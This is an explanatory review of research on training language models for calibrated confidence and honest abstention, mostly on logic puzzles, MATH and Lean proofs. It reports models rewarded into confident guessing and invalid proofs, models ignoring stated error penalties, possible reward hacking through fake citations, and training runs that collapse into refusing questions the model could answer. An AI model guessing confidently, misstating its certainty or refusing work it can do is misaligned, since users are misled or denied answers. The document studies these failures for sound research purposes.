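# Training language models for calibrated self-assessment and honest abstention in formal reasoning

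## Why rewarding correct answers teaches models to guess

Language models are programs that learn to write from very large amounts of text. They can now produce mathematical proofs and solve logic puzzles that take people hours, but their wrong answers and invalid proofs usually sound as confident as correct ones, so a reader who cannot check the work has little way to tell them apart. Calibrated self-assessment and honest abstention would help. A model with calibrated self-assessment states how likely its output is to be right, and its outputs turn out right about as often as stated. A model that abstains honestly declines to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know", when its chance of being right is low.

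Much of the research on calibrated self-assessment and honest abstention changes the reward used in training. Some schemes penalise wrong answers, some score the confidence a model states, some give credit for individual steps, and some use a proof checker or a second model to judge the output. Formal reasoning is a convenient place to try these schemes because others can check whether its outputs are right. The term broadly covers proofs written for a proof assistant (a program that checks proofs mechanically), logic puzzles with fixed rules, and mathematical proofs in ordinary language that a judge reads step by step.

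### The payoff for a guess

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, which produces a base model. Post-training then changes its behaviour, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a procedure scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. When a program can check the answer, this is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The program usually gives an answer-only reward, which is 1 if the final answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise.

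Suppose the model's best answer to a problem has probability *p* of being right. Its options are then as follows.

| Response | Reward if the best answer is right | Reward if it is wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the best answer | 1 | 0 | *p* |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) points out that under the standard training reward, guessing is never worse than abstaining, because the probability *p* of a correct answer cannot fall below 0. Guessing is strictly better whenever *p* is above 0. A model with a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems expects 5 points from guessing on all of them and none from abstaining.

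A payoff table does not change a model by itself; the training algorithm has to turn rewards into adjustments. A common choice is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several responses to the same problem and compares them with one another. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, give the formula for the "advantage" of each response:

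advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

GRPO makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely, and an advantage further from zero has a stronger effect. For example, a group of four responses to one puzzle might contain a right answer, two wrong answers and an "I don't know". The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or +1.73. The two wrong answers and the "I don't know" each get −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58.

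The update therefore pushes the abstention down exactly as much as each wrong answer. But the right answer and the two wrong ones are all attempts, and together they receive +0.58 while the abstention receives −0.58, so on balance the update moves the model towards attempting. If all four responses had failed, every reward would equal the mean and the group would not push the model in any direction. An abstention can never score above its group's average, because 0 is the lowest reward.

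Some researchers, including Mohamadi and colleagues, use a variant called Dr. GRPO that subtracts the mean but skips the division. The advantages in the example would then be +0.75 and −0.25, with the same signs as before. The division discards the scale of the rewards, so with it, a right answer worth 10 points instead of 1 would still get an advantage of +1.73.

### The argument from binary grading

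The tests that developers use to compare finished models create the same incentive. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this incentive central to its explanation of hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence.

They start with pretraining, which they show would produce errors even from error-free text. The proof links generating text to a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can serve as a classifier for that task by counting a statement as valid when the model assigns it a high enough probability. The model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice this classifier's error rate, minus some correction terms that are usually small. The classifier must often go wrong where the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training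 text appear exactly once, one should expect a base model to make up at least 20% of birthdays.

One of those correction terms measures how badly calibrated the model is, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps it small. If a model gave systematically too much or too little probability to the statements it favours, multiplying those probabilities by a constant would improve its predictions, and training would make that adjustment. They reprint calibration charts for OpenAI's GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, from before and after reinforcement learning, to illustrate how a well-calibrated base model can become less calibrated after post-training. So a base model may hold usable information about its own uncertainty, which later training can use or damage.

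Post-training ought to remove many of the remaining errors, since a model can always decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that grading prevents this. They call a grader binary if it gives every answer either 1 or 0 and every abstention 0. Abstaining is then never the best choice, whatever a test-taker believes about which answers are correct, because at least one answer earns the point. Some answer therefore has a positive chance of scoring, while an abstention has none. They also compare an imaginary Model A, which signals its uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates, with a Model B that is the same except that it guesses whenever A would abstain. B scores higher on a binary test, so a developer who picks models by their scores will pick B.

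Kalai and colleagues then found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks, including the mathematical tests MATH and Omni-MATH, use binary grading. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade responses on a ten-point scale, but even there "I don't know" may score below a fair response that contains a hallucination. They therefore doubt that a few more hallucination tests would change much. They propose rescoring the benchmarks that developers already compete on and stating the penalty for errors in each question. With a penalty of 9 points, for example, answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than 90% confident.

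It is less clear how much of actual model behaviour this explains. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper he co-wrote, Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical". The result about binary graders identifies the response that scores highest under a given rule, but it doesn't estimate how many of a model's errors come from that rule. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both capability (the model cannot retrieve the fact) and incentive (the model gets no reward for abstaining) as causes, but do not separate the two empirically. The distinction matters for fixing the problem through the reward, because a better reward can turn an error caused by ignorance into an abstention only if the model has some internal sign that it doesn't know the answer.

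Experiments on trained models give the incentive account some support. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) built a set of mathematics problems that are unanswerable because information is missing or ambiguous. Standard reinforcement learning could cut the rate at which models refuse such problems by more than 80%. When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training material, much of the refusal behaviour came back, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. This is closer to a causal test than anything in the theory, because the experiments changed the training itself. The quick recovery also suggests that the models had kept some ability to recognise unanswerable problems and that the usual training did not reward them for using it.

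Mohamadi and colleagues tested whether instructions could discourage guessing without new training. They gave eleven leading models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The prompt allowed abstention, announced a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, and asked the model to maximise its expected score. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and gets one question in ten wrong averages about −9 points a question, while one that always abstains scores 0. The result fits the view that training had ingrained the habit of answering, but it cannot show which part of the training did so. The models tested were from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

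### Right answers from wrong steps

Even a model that never guessed could mislead if it were rewarded only for correct answers. Cancelling the two 6s in the fraction 16/64 leaves 1/4, which happens to be correct, and a program that compares final answers gives this full marks. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI on a model for writing proofs, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe this as a basic limitation of the usual method, because a model can reach the correct answer through flawed logic or errors that cancel out. They acknowledge that answer-only rewards took models to near-perfect results on competitions such as AIME, an American contest that asks only for a number. But models trained this way often write invalid proofs, and when judging proofs, they often accept ones with obvious flaws, including their own.

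Proofs are also difficult to reward because a problem like "show that there are infinitely many primes" already states its conclusion. There is no final answer to compare with a reference, so rewarding a proof requires judging the argument itself.

A program can judge proofs written in a suitable formal language. Lean is the best-known example in this line of research. The user writes a statement and then a series of commands, called tactics, that each transform what remains to be proved. Lean checks each tactic against the rules of logic and accepts the proof only if nothing remains to be proved. The proof below shows that if *p* is true and *p* implies *q*, then *q* is true.

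```
theorem modus_ponens (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hpq : p → q) : q := by
  apply hpq
  exact hp
```

The first line gives the statement and names the two assumptions `hp` and `hpq`. The goal is then *q*. The tactic `apply hpq` uses the implication to reduce the goal to *p*, and `exact hp` proves *p*. If the last line were `exact hpq`, Lean would reject it, because a proof that *p* implies *q* is not a proof of *p*.

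An answer-only reward cannot apply to this theorem. A whole-proof reward equals the checker's verdict on the complete proof, so the faulty version gets 0, the same as nonsense would. A step-level reward, also called a process reward, scores individual steps. It could credit `apply hpq`, which is valid and useful, but not the line after it. This gives the model more to learn from when complete proofs are rare, but it risks rewarding the many tactics that Lean accepts as valid but that don't advance the proof.

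Outside Lean, a person or a verifier (a language model trained to assess proofs) usually judges the proof. A verifier can read ordinary mathematical prose, which Lean cannot, but it can also be wrong. Lean is far more reliable, but it checks only whether a proof establishes the formal statement, not whether that statement captures the intended problem.

A proof checker does not remove the incentive to guess. If the reward is 1 or 0 for the whole proof, a failed proof and an admission of failure both earn 0. But a guess does less harm when the proof can be checked. Anyone who runs Lean will see a bad proof fail, so a wild attempt mostly wastes computing time, whereas a bad proof in ordinary language may convince its reader.

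### What "more reliable" can mean

Plain accuracy, the share of all problems that a model gets right, treats a wrong answer and an abstention the same. They can be distinguished by using coverage, the share of problems the model answers, together with conditional accuracy, the share of those answers that are correct. Suppose a careful model answers 60 of 100 problems and abstains on the other 40. A guessing model gives the same 60 answers and also guesses on the other 40, getting 10% of those guesses right.

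| | Careful model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 48 | 52 |
| Wrong | 12 | 48 |
| "I don't know" | 40 | 0 |
| Coverage | 60% | 100% |
| Conditional accuracy | 80% | 52% |
| Total answer-only reward | 48 | 52 |

The guessing model earns four more points and makes four times as many errors. Real results can look similar. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the work with Kalai, compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older model is slightly ahead on accuracy, but its conditional accuracy is about 24%, compared with 46% for the newer one. The models differ in many ways besides willingness to abstain, so the comparison illustrates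 the measures better than it tests any one cause. It does show that a model can be built to abstain on about half of a hard test.

Neither measure is safe alone. A model that answers a single easy problem and skips the other 99 has a conditional accuracy of 100%.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the statistician A. P. Dawid, in which a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain, and likewise for every other forecast. Suppose the careful model assigns 90% confidence to 40 of its answers, of which 36 are right, and 60% to the other 20, of which 12 are right. It is perfectly calibrated. If it had assigned 90% to all 60, it would have been overconfident by ten percentage points, since 48 of the 60, or 80%, are right.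 A model that is right half the time and assigns 50% to every answer is also calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

A claim that a training scheme makes a model "more reliable" can refer to three different improvements. The first is fewer false answers or invalid proofs among those the model delivers. A model can achieve this by solving more problems or merely by attempting fewer, so the error count should be reported with the coverage. The second is sounder reasoning steps. Counts of correct final answers cannot establish this, as the example of the cancelled 6s shows, so a person or a program has to check the steps. The third is more accurate self-assessment, where the model's stated confidence, its grade for its own proof, or its "I don't know" matches the quality of its work. An improvement of one kind need not bring the others. If the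 guessing model attached a confidence of 10% to each of its 40 extra answers, those answers would be perfectly calibrated, but 36 of them would still be wrong.

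## Penalising wrong answers on logic puzzles

If an answer-only reward trains models to guess because wrong answers carry no penalty, the obvious remedy is to add one. Mohamadi and colleagues call their version Reinforced Hesitation. A correct answer earns +1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −λ, where λ is a penalty the developer sets before training. With λ at 0, the scheme is the same as the answer-only reward.

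### The answer threshold

Suppose again that the model's best answer has probability *p* of being right. Answering earns 1 with probability *p* and −λ with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected reward is

*p* − λ(1 − *p*) = (1 + λ)*p* − λ

Abstaining earns 0. Answering is therefore the better choice only when (1 + λ)*p* is greater than λ, or

*p* > λ / (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the answer threshold. It is 1/2 when λ is 1, 5/6 (about 83%) when λ is 5, and 10/11 (about 91%) when λ is 10.

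The model isn't given *p*, so it has to learn from training which problems it tends to fail. The earlier group of four responses had one right answer, two wrong answers and an "I don't know". With λ at 1, their rewards are 1, −1, −1 and 0, with a mean of −0.25. Under Dr. GRPO, the advantage is then +1.25 for the right answer, −0.75 for each wrong answer and +0.25 for the abstention. With the answer-only reward, the abstention's advantage was −0.25.

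An abstention gets a positive advantage when the group's mean reward is below 0, which happens exactly when the share of correct answers among the group's attempts is below λ/(1+λ). So each update pushes the model towards abstaining on problems where its success rate is below this threshold, and away from abstaining on the others. Experiments are needed to show whether the model can learn to tell the two kinds of problem apart.

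### Knights and knaves

Mohamadi and colleagues ran their main experiment on Knights and Knaves puzzles, set on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The solver has to work out who is which. Suppose Anya says, "Ben and I are both knaves." Anya can't be a knight, because then her statement would be true and she would be a knave. So she is a knave and her statement is false. Since they are not both knaves, Ben must be a knight.

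Each puzzle in the experiment has five, six or seven inhabitants, who each make a statement. Five inhabitants allow 32 possible solutions and seven allow 128, so a blind guess rarely succeeds. About two thirds of the puzzles are easy, with statements such as "Eurydice is a knight or Quillan is a knave". The hard ones nest several conditions inside one another.

The researchers trained Alibaba's small Qwen3-1.7B model on 80,000 puzzles and kept 10,000 for testing. They used Dr. GRPO to train a separate model for each penalty λ (0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20). Apart from a few settings at λ = 0, only the penalty differed between runs. The prompt always allowed abstention. A response that broke the required format or ran past 4,096 tokens (word fragments) lost a further 0.5λ.

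With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty λ of 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2% in the training curves, and the models abstained on roughly 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. Other figures from the same experiment suggest a slightly higher error rate at λ = 1, where the model solved 77.5% of puzzles and abstained on 19.5%. The remaining 3% were errors and malformed responses, about a fifth of the error rate without a penalty.

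In the run at λ = 10, the model was abstaining on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80 of 312. By step 300 it was abstaining on about 10% of them, while abstention on hard puzzles stayed above 95% throughout. The recovery shows that the model had not lost the ability to solve the easy puzzles. It finished with an error rate below 1%.

At λ = 20 the model learned to abstain on every puzzle. This was a failure of training, because the same model could have learned a better policy. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored the λ = 10 model with a penalty of 20, it averaged +0.559 per puzzle, whereas constant abstention earns 0. Che and colleagues have a theory of how abstention takes over like this.

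The models abstained appropriately on some puzzles but too often on others. On one hard puzzle, the model trained without a penalty was right in 41% of its attempts and wrong in 48%. The λ = 1 model abstained in 70% of its attempts at that puzzle and was wrong in only 8%, which is consistent with its 50% threshold. But it also abstained in 53% of its attempts at another puzzle, which the penalty-free model solved 84% of the time, well above that threshold. The λ = 10 model abstained in 72% of its attempts at a third puzzle, which the penalty-free model solved every time.

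Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 abstaining responses and found that 59% cited effort or time, with phrases such as "This is taking too long", while 14% described reasoning that had reached an impasse. The prompt had told the models to abstain if they could not finish within about 4,000 tokens. Before training, the model exceeded that limit on 90% of hard puzzles and 25% of easy ones. Some of the learned abstention on hard puzzles may therefore reflect the token limit rather than doubt about an answer.

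### The price in coverage

Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition-style problems. Each result below is an average over 16 attempts at each of 2,538 problems.

| λ | Answer threshold | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.48% | 0.08% | 11.44% | 88.6% |
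| 1 | 50% | 87.61% | 6.13% | 6.25% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.78% | 8.16% | 6.05% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.81% | 12.96% | 5.23% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.85% | 34.39% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 reduces errors by 5.2 percentage points and correct answers by only 0.9. About 1.4 points of the drop in errors come from fewer malformed responses, which count as wrong, rather than from better judgement.

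Raising λ from 5 to 10 sacrifices many more correct answers for each error avoided than the previous step did. It removes another 2.5 points of errors but also 19 points of correct answers, or between seven and eight correct answers per error. This is worthwhile if an error does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good, but if it does only five times as much, the λ = 5 model is better.

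A model that answers fewer problems would make fewer errors even if it abstained at random. If the λ = 0 model skipped 34% of the problems at random, its wrong answers would fall from 11.4% to about 7.5% of all problems, and its conditional accuracy would stay at 88.6%. By this estimate, lost coverage alone accounts for a little under half of the improvement in the error rate at λ = 10. Most of the rest comes from abstaining on problems the model would have got wrong. At λ = 1, random skipping would explain only 0.7 points of the 5.2-point improvement.

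A more direct check is the λ = 0 model's accuracy on the problems that the other models usually decline. It got 33.6% of its attempts right on the 154 problems that the λ = 1 model declined, so those abstentions were well chosen. On the 878 problems that the λ = 10 model declined, it was right 75.2% of the time. This is below the 91% threshold, so declining them as a group makes sense at that penalty. But it is high enough that an "I don't know" from the λ = 10 model is weak evidence that the system can't solve a problem.

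The MATH results call for some caution. Mohamadi and colleagues chose the best checkpoint from each training run using the same 2,538 problems on which they report results, and they say a separate test set would have been cleaner. The reward also still depends only on the final answer, and nobody checked the reasoning steps.

They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions that depend more on knowing facts than on reasoning. A penalty can teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, but it adds little knowledge. Conditional accuracy rose from 50.1% with no penalty to 87.0% at λ = 5, but the model then answered only 7% of the questions. At λ = 10 it abstained on 99.6%. Unlike the total abstention on puzzles at λ = 20, this was close to the right response, because none of the medical models had reached the 91% conditional accuracy needed to justify answering.

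### Telling a model the penalty

Stating the penalty in the prompt would be much simpler, and take less compute, than training a separate model for every penalty. But the eleven leading models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested mostly did not follow such instructions. None of them abstained on any of 1,273 medical questions. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, OpenAI's GPT-4o raised its abstention rate from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% at a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-Chat went from 1.6% to 10.9%. These increases are far too small, because at a penalty of 100 a model should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 99%, and the models' accuracy on GPQA ranged from 24% to 74%.

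In one transcript, with a penalty of 5 for wrong answers, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that a question about salaries was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest reply, but then gave a wrong number. In cases like this, the model stated its uncertainty but did not abstain.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, distinguishes a model's willingness to abstain from its sensitivity to the stakes. He tested twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions, and stated the answer threshold in the prompt. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points.

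Poor self-knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. In a further test, Moon gave the models a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, then asked them to give that answer or abstain. They only had to compare the probability with a stated threshold. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), they averaged about 0.04.

Larger models may do better. Moon notes that in a case study by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than a model that always abstains.

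Another possible shortcut is to train one model on many penalties so that it learns to adjust to the one given in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this on MATH, drawing the penalty λ at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 for each problem. The model abstained more when the penalty in the prompt was higher, but its abstention rate moved by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. A model trained with λ fixed at 3.6, the average of the five values, did slightly better overall.

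Because the penalties average 3.6, a model that ignores the stated penalty gets the same expected reward as it would under a fixed penalty of 3.6. Training can therefore settle on a single compromise, and the model gains more only if it learns to use the number in the prompt. Moon got a similar result when he trained a 7-billion-parameter model on varying thresholds. After training on two thresholds, the model's decisions did not follow new ones consistently. A version trained on four answered less often as the threshold rose, but it still failed a test that Moon had set in advance, mainly because it often departed from the rule it was trained on.

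### Asking again

A model that abstains on a puzzle may answer it on another attempt, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each puzzle to the λ = 1 model repeatedly until it answered, up to 64 times. Correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%.

The share of wrong or malformed responses grew from 3% to 7%. About four in five of the recovered answers were therefore right, compared with about 96% of the answers given at the first attempt. This is still a good result for overall accuracy, since taking a majority vote among repeated answers from the λ = 0 model raised its accuracy only from 85% to 88%. But anyone who keeps asking until the model answers loses some of the protection against wrong answers that abstention offered.

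A variant tries the most cautious model first and, after each abstention, passes the problem to the next most cautious. On MATH, a chain of models trained with λ = 10, 5, 2 and 1 got 88.5% of problems right, the same as the λ = 0 model alone, but got only 6.9% wrong instead of 11.4%. It needed an average of 1.53 queries per problem. Adding the λ = 0 model at the end increased correct answers by 1.4 points and errors by 3.1 points. The four-model chain recovers most of the coverage lost to abstention with modest extra computation per problem, but it requires training and storing four models.

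### Changing the reward for abstaining

Another way to set the same trade-off is to fix the penalty and vary the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and a variable reward *r* for "I don't know". Answering has the higher expected reward when 2*p* − 1 is greater than *r*, so the answer threshold is (1 + *r*)/2. With *r* at 0, the reward is the same as in Reinforced Hesitation at λ = 1. With *r* at −0.95, abstaining is almost as bad as being wrong, and the threshold is 2.5%.

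Granite-3.3-2B, a small model from IBM, did not learn to abstain on MATH problems from reinforcement learning alone. At *r* = −0.25, it ended with 66% right, 34% wrong and no abstentions. Before training, it had abstained on just 0.03% of problems, and GRPO can reinforce only the responses that it samples. With eight responses per problem, about one group in 400 would have contained an abstention.

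Jha and colleagues therefore added a preliminary stage in which the model learned from examples to say "I don't know" to questions it had previously got wrong. After that, the reward did control abstention, which rose from 5.4% at *r* = −0.95 to 96.1% at *r* = 0. But the model became much worse at mathematics. At *r* = −0.95 it answered nearly everything and was right on only 25% of problems. At *r* = −0.5 it abstained on 44%, and its conditional accuracy was 39%, well below the 66% accuracy of the model that never abstained. They attribute a similar shortfall on medical questions to the preliminary stage, after which about 60% of the model's responses were abstentions.

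The test set had only about 100 problems, so small differences mean little, but the loss of accuracy is large. The results for Qwen3.5-4B at moderate penalties show that a model can be trained to abstain without such a loss. The Granite runs show that a model can abstain often and still give poor answers, and that it must already abstain sometimes before a reward can shape that behaviour.

*TIAR* (2026) raises a different concern, that rewards of +1, 0 and −1 fix the threshold at 50% for every question, however hard. It proposes an abstention reward that depends on how often the model's attempts at a question succeed. But a fixed threshold is not obviously a defect, because difficulty already enters the decision through *p*. The threshold should vary only if some errors are worse than others.

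### Stopping partway through the reasoning

In all these schemes the model decides whether to abstain as part of its response, often after a long stretch of reasoning. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking at every token whether to continue. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention a fixed amount between them. The system estimates the probability that the final answer will be right, given the reasoning so far, and applies the answer threshold at each token, stopping as soon as the estimate falls below the reward for abstaining.

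The estimate comes from a probe, a small network that reads the language model's internal activations. Davidov and colleagues train the probe on complete solutions labelled right or wrong and leave the language model unchanged. They prove that, with perfect estimates, this rule's average reward is at least as high as that of a model that always finishes or a rule that decides from the problem alone. It can do worse than a rule that waits until a fixed later point, because reasoning that starts badly sometimes recovers.

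They tested the method on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, and set the threshold so that the system abstained on 90% of them. Microsoft's Phi-3, which solves 16% of the problems when it answers everything, was right on 64% of those it still answered, while the best competing method reached 34%. For a mathematical version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which normally solves 43%, the figures were 91% and 75%. A probe trained on school-level problems worked almost as well on the competition problems, which suggests it picks up general signs of failing reasoning. At least for problems like these, the models carry internal information about whether they will succeed, without any special training to produce it.

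Coverage falls sharply at this setting. Out of 100 olympiad problems, Phi-3 would answer ten and get about six right, whereas without abstention it would get 16 right and 84 wrong. The gains at milder settings are smaller. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems of which both models already solve close to 88%, abstaining on one problem in ten raised conditional accuracy to 92%. Stopping early also saves computing time, since on average the system abstained within the first half of a solution.

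## When the penalty makes a model stop answering

The puzzle model trained with an error penalty of 20 learned to abstain on everything, even though its reward rule favours answering whenever the chance of being right exceeds the answer threshold. Training makes many small adjustments, each in whatever direction raises the reward at that moment, rather than jumping straight to the best policy under the rule. Che and colleagues prove that under certain conditions these adjustments produce a model that refuses almost every question, including ones it would nearly always get right.

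### The probability of answering as a gate

They describe the decision to answer as a gate. For each question, the model answers with probability

σ(*v*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*v*))

This is the logistic function, which turns any number *v* into a probability. The model answers half the time when *v* is 0, 88% of the time when *v* is 2, and about 0.1% of the time when *v* is −7. Training raises or lowers *v*.

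As before, an attempt has an expected score of *m* = (1 + λ)*p* − λ, so the expected reward for the question is σ(*v*) × *m*. Training moves *v* in proportion to the slope of this expected reward (its gradient), which is

σ(*v*)(1 − σ(*v*)) × *m*

The gradient has the correct sign, since *m* is negative exactly when *p* is below the answer threshold. Its size depends on the factor σ(*v*)(1 − σ(*v*)). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers 0.1% of the time, which leaves almost no attempts to learn from.

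Developers often add a safeguard against drifting too far from the original model. They subtract β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. One might expect this KL penalty to pull harder and harder as a model approaches total abstention. But if *v*₀ is the original value of *v*, the slope of the KL divergence is σ(*v*)(1 − σ(*v*)) × (*v* − *v*₀), which contains the same factor. The two forces together move *v* in proportion to

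σ(*v*)(1 − σ(*v*)) × [*m* − β(*v* − *v*₀)]

As *v* falls from 2 to −7, its distance from the original value grows to 9, but the factor multiplying that distance shrinks from about 0.1 to 0.001. The pull back towards answering therefore weakens along with the reward gradient.

The KL penalty for total abstention is also small. For a model that originally answers 88% of the time, switching to constant abstention gives a KL divergence of about 2.1. At a β of 0.05, the top of the range that Che and colleagues consider typical, this subtracts about 0.11 points per question. The KL divergence in the opposite direction would grow without limit as the probability of answering approached 0, but standard training doesn't use it.

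### Three conditions for collapse

The shrinking factor slows learning, but it cannot by itself make a model abstain on questions it answers well. If every question had its own gate, *v* would rise where *m* was positive and fall where it was negative, and the model would end up close to the intended rule. Che and colleagues identify three conditions for collapse, and removing any one of them prevents collapse in the class of models they analyse.

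One condition is that answering everything loses points on average, which happens when the average *p* is below the answer threshold. Another is that the model chooses whether to abstain during training, rather than having a cut-off applied to its answers later. The remaining condition is that questions share a bounded readout. In the theory, this means that *v* is the sum of a term common to all questions and a weighted signal between 0 and 1 that reflects how promising the question looks. Lowering the common term quickly stops the losses on hard questions, but it also closes the gate on easy ones. Because the signal is bounded, its weight limits how far apart the *v* values of easy and hard questions can be, and that weight grows only with the logarithm of training time.

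Suppose λ is 4.5, which puts the answer threshold at 0.82. Suppose also that 80% of the training questions are hard, with *p* = 0.25, and 20% are easy, with *p* = 0.95. An attempt at a hard question scores −3.125 on average, and an attempt at an easy one scores +0.725.

| Policy | Coverage | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | −2.36 |
| Answer a random 10% of questions | 10% | −0.24 |
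| Abstain on everything | 0% | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | 20% | +0.145 |

A model's reward keeps rising as it moves from the first policy to the third. The model gains 94% of the available improvement, so its reward curve looks much like that of a successful run. Che and colleagues prove that the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is training time. A developer who watched only the mean reward would see it rise quickly and then level off near 0. Measuring coverage, especially on easy questions, would reveal the problem.

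The collapse can reverse. As the signal's weight grows, the few remaining attempts shift towards the easy questions, the mean reward eventually turns positive, and the gate can reopen. But the time this takes grows exponentially with the weight the signal needs, so it may be far longer than any realistic training run.

### How GRPO erases the penalty

GRPO adds a separate problem because it divides by the spread of the rewards in each group. Suppose a group of eight responses to one question contains one answer and seven abstentions.

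| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the answer | 1 | −λ |
| Mean of the group | 1/8 | −λ/8 |
| Standard deviation | √7/8 | λ√7/8 |
| Advantage of the answer | +√7 | −√7 |

The penalty λ appears in both the reward and the standard deviation, so it cancels. A lone wrong answer gets an advantage of −√7, or about −2.65, whether the developer sets the penalty at 1 or 100. On average, the lone answer's advantage is √7(2*p* − 1), which is positive whenever *p* is above 1/2, so the threshold for answering moves from λ/(1+λ) to 1/2.

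At λ = 4.5, this reverses the intended training effect for every question with *p* between 0.5 and 0.82. An attempt at a question with *p* = 0.7 loses 0.65 points on average under the rule, but a lone attempt gets an average advantage of +1.06, so GRPO makes answering more likely.

The penalty matters again when attempts are more common. If the group contains one right answer, one wrong answer and six abstentions, the advantages at λ = 4.5 are +0.92 for the right answer and −2.59 for the wrong one, so on balance the update discourages answering. Training therefore pushes the model towards answering questions in this middle band when attempts are rare and away from it when they are frequent. Che and colleagues show that if each such question has its own gate, its answer rate settles at roughly one attempt per group. The group size, rather than the penalty, then determines how often the model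 answers.

Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, keeps the penalty, so at λ = 4.5 a lone wrong answer gets −3.94 and a lone right answer gets +0.875. But it can still collapse under the three conditions. Discarding groups in which every response gets the same reward, another common adjustment, doesn't prevent collapse either. It makes each update stronger but requires proportionately more sampled responses, so the reward's expected push per sampled response stays the same.

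### Simulations and trained models

Che and colleagues first simulated a population of questions with success rates of 0.9 and 0.2, using a penalty of 4.5. They varied how well the model's internal signal distinguished the two kinds. The best possible policy would have answered 3.5%, 25.9% or 46.9% of questions, depending on signal quality. After training with abstention as an action, in every case, the model answered no questions when it took whichever option was more likely. As predicted, this collapse did not occur with a penalty of 1, because the average success rate of 0.55 exceeded the threshold of 0.5. Also as predicted, a model with a separate gate for each question reached the ideal coverage of 25.9% at the middle signal quality.

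They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions, of which 80% were hard for the model and 20% were easy. Each response had to begin with one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so they could read the probability of answering directly. They also used a training method that does not divide by the standard deviation, so any collapse could not have been caused by the penalty being erased, as it is in GRPO.

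In all three runs, the model's median probability of answering across 500 held-out easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates. By update 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. The model could still answer these questions correctly. When the researchers forced it to respond, it was right 94–97% of the time throughout training.

A control removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the KL penalty on them. The median probability of answering easy questions stayed at 1.000 in all three pairs of runs. This is strong evidence that losses on the hard questions made the model stop answering the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient on a fixed set of test questions was 0 and the gradient from the KL penalty was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control, the reward gradient at the same point was 108.

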